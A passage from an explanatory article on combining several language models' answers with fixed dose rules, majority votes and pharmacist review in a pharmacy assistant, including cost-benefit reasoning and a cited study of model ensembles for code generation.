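| Person | The question and the models' answers | An approval, a correction or a request for details | The queue is too long, or the reviewer approves answers out of habit. |

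If 60% of the wrong answers recommend a dose above the pharmacy's written limit, a rule that catches all of these answers cuts one model's error rate from 4% to 1.6%. The three-way vote with half the errors shared only reached 2.1%, at three times the price. Using both would bring the rate to about 0.85% if the rule catches shared and unshared errors equally often. The benefit depends on the kinds of mistakes the models make, since a dose limit can't catch omissions.

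Programming has the best checks of this kind because a computer can run the answer. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) gave ten small open-weight models programming problems and bugs to fix, then ran tests on the results. In one comparison, the number of problems solved by at least one model was 83% higher than the number solved by the best single model.

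Picking the programs most similar to the others fell short of this potential. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the "popularity trap", because models often wrote the same wrong program. Picking programs that differed from each other achieved up to 95% of the potential. This strategy is sensible when tests can reject the bad candidates afterward. It would be dangerous in a pharmacy without a similar check, because a customer can't safely try several doses to find the right one.

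Even a different kind of check can share a model's errors if that model helped build it. If A's model writes the dose rule from memory, it may again leave out the single-dose limit, so the pharmacy should take its limits from the product label and have a pharmacist approve them. Similarly, if a model writes both a program and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the task. A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the models' answer is less likely to be persuaded by a fluent mistake.

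### When the extra checking is worth it

A check pays for itself when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs. If it lowers the chance of a wrong answer by Δ and a wrong answer does harm worth *H* on average, the check is worthwhile when

$$\Delta \times H > \text{extra cost per question}$$

Suppose each call costs one cent, and adding two more calls for a majority vote with common errors lowers the error rate by 1.9 percentage points. The extra calls are worth buying if an average wrong answer costs more than about a dollar. Wrong advice about medicines usually costs far more than that, so the price of the calls is rarely the main objection. Delay, lost availability and the reviewers' time matter more. If a pharmacist's review costs $2, requiring all three models to agree costs about $98 for each error caught beyond those the majority vote catches. That is worth paying to catch an overdose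 but not a wrong delivery date.

Whether to compare several models' answers also depends on whether someone can undo a mistake. A customer who gets the wrong opening hours can look them up again, and an employee can correct an assistant's draft before sending it. A bank transfer, a deleted database or a swallowed pill is much harder to reverse. An assistant that carries out long tasks can therefore use one model to prepare an order and compare several only just before placing it.

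Some mistakes can be corrected for a limited time. If a customer asks in the morning about a tablet he plans to take at night, the assistant can answer at once while a slower comparison of several models' answers runs in the background. If the comparison finds a problem, a pharmacist has until the evening to call him. This doesn't help someone who takes the tablet as soon as he gets the first answer.

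The pharmacy can therefore set different rules for different questions. One model with ordinary failover is enough for questions about opening hours and deliveries. The assistant checks every answer that contains a dose against the fixed limits and the interaction database, and shows it to the customer only if at least two models agree on the dose. If they disagree, or an outage leaves only one running, the assistant holds the answer and passes the question to a pharmacist.
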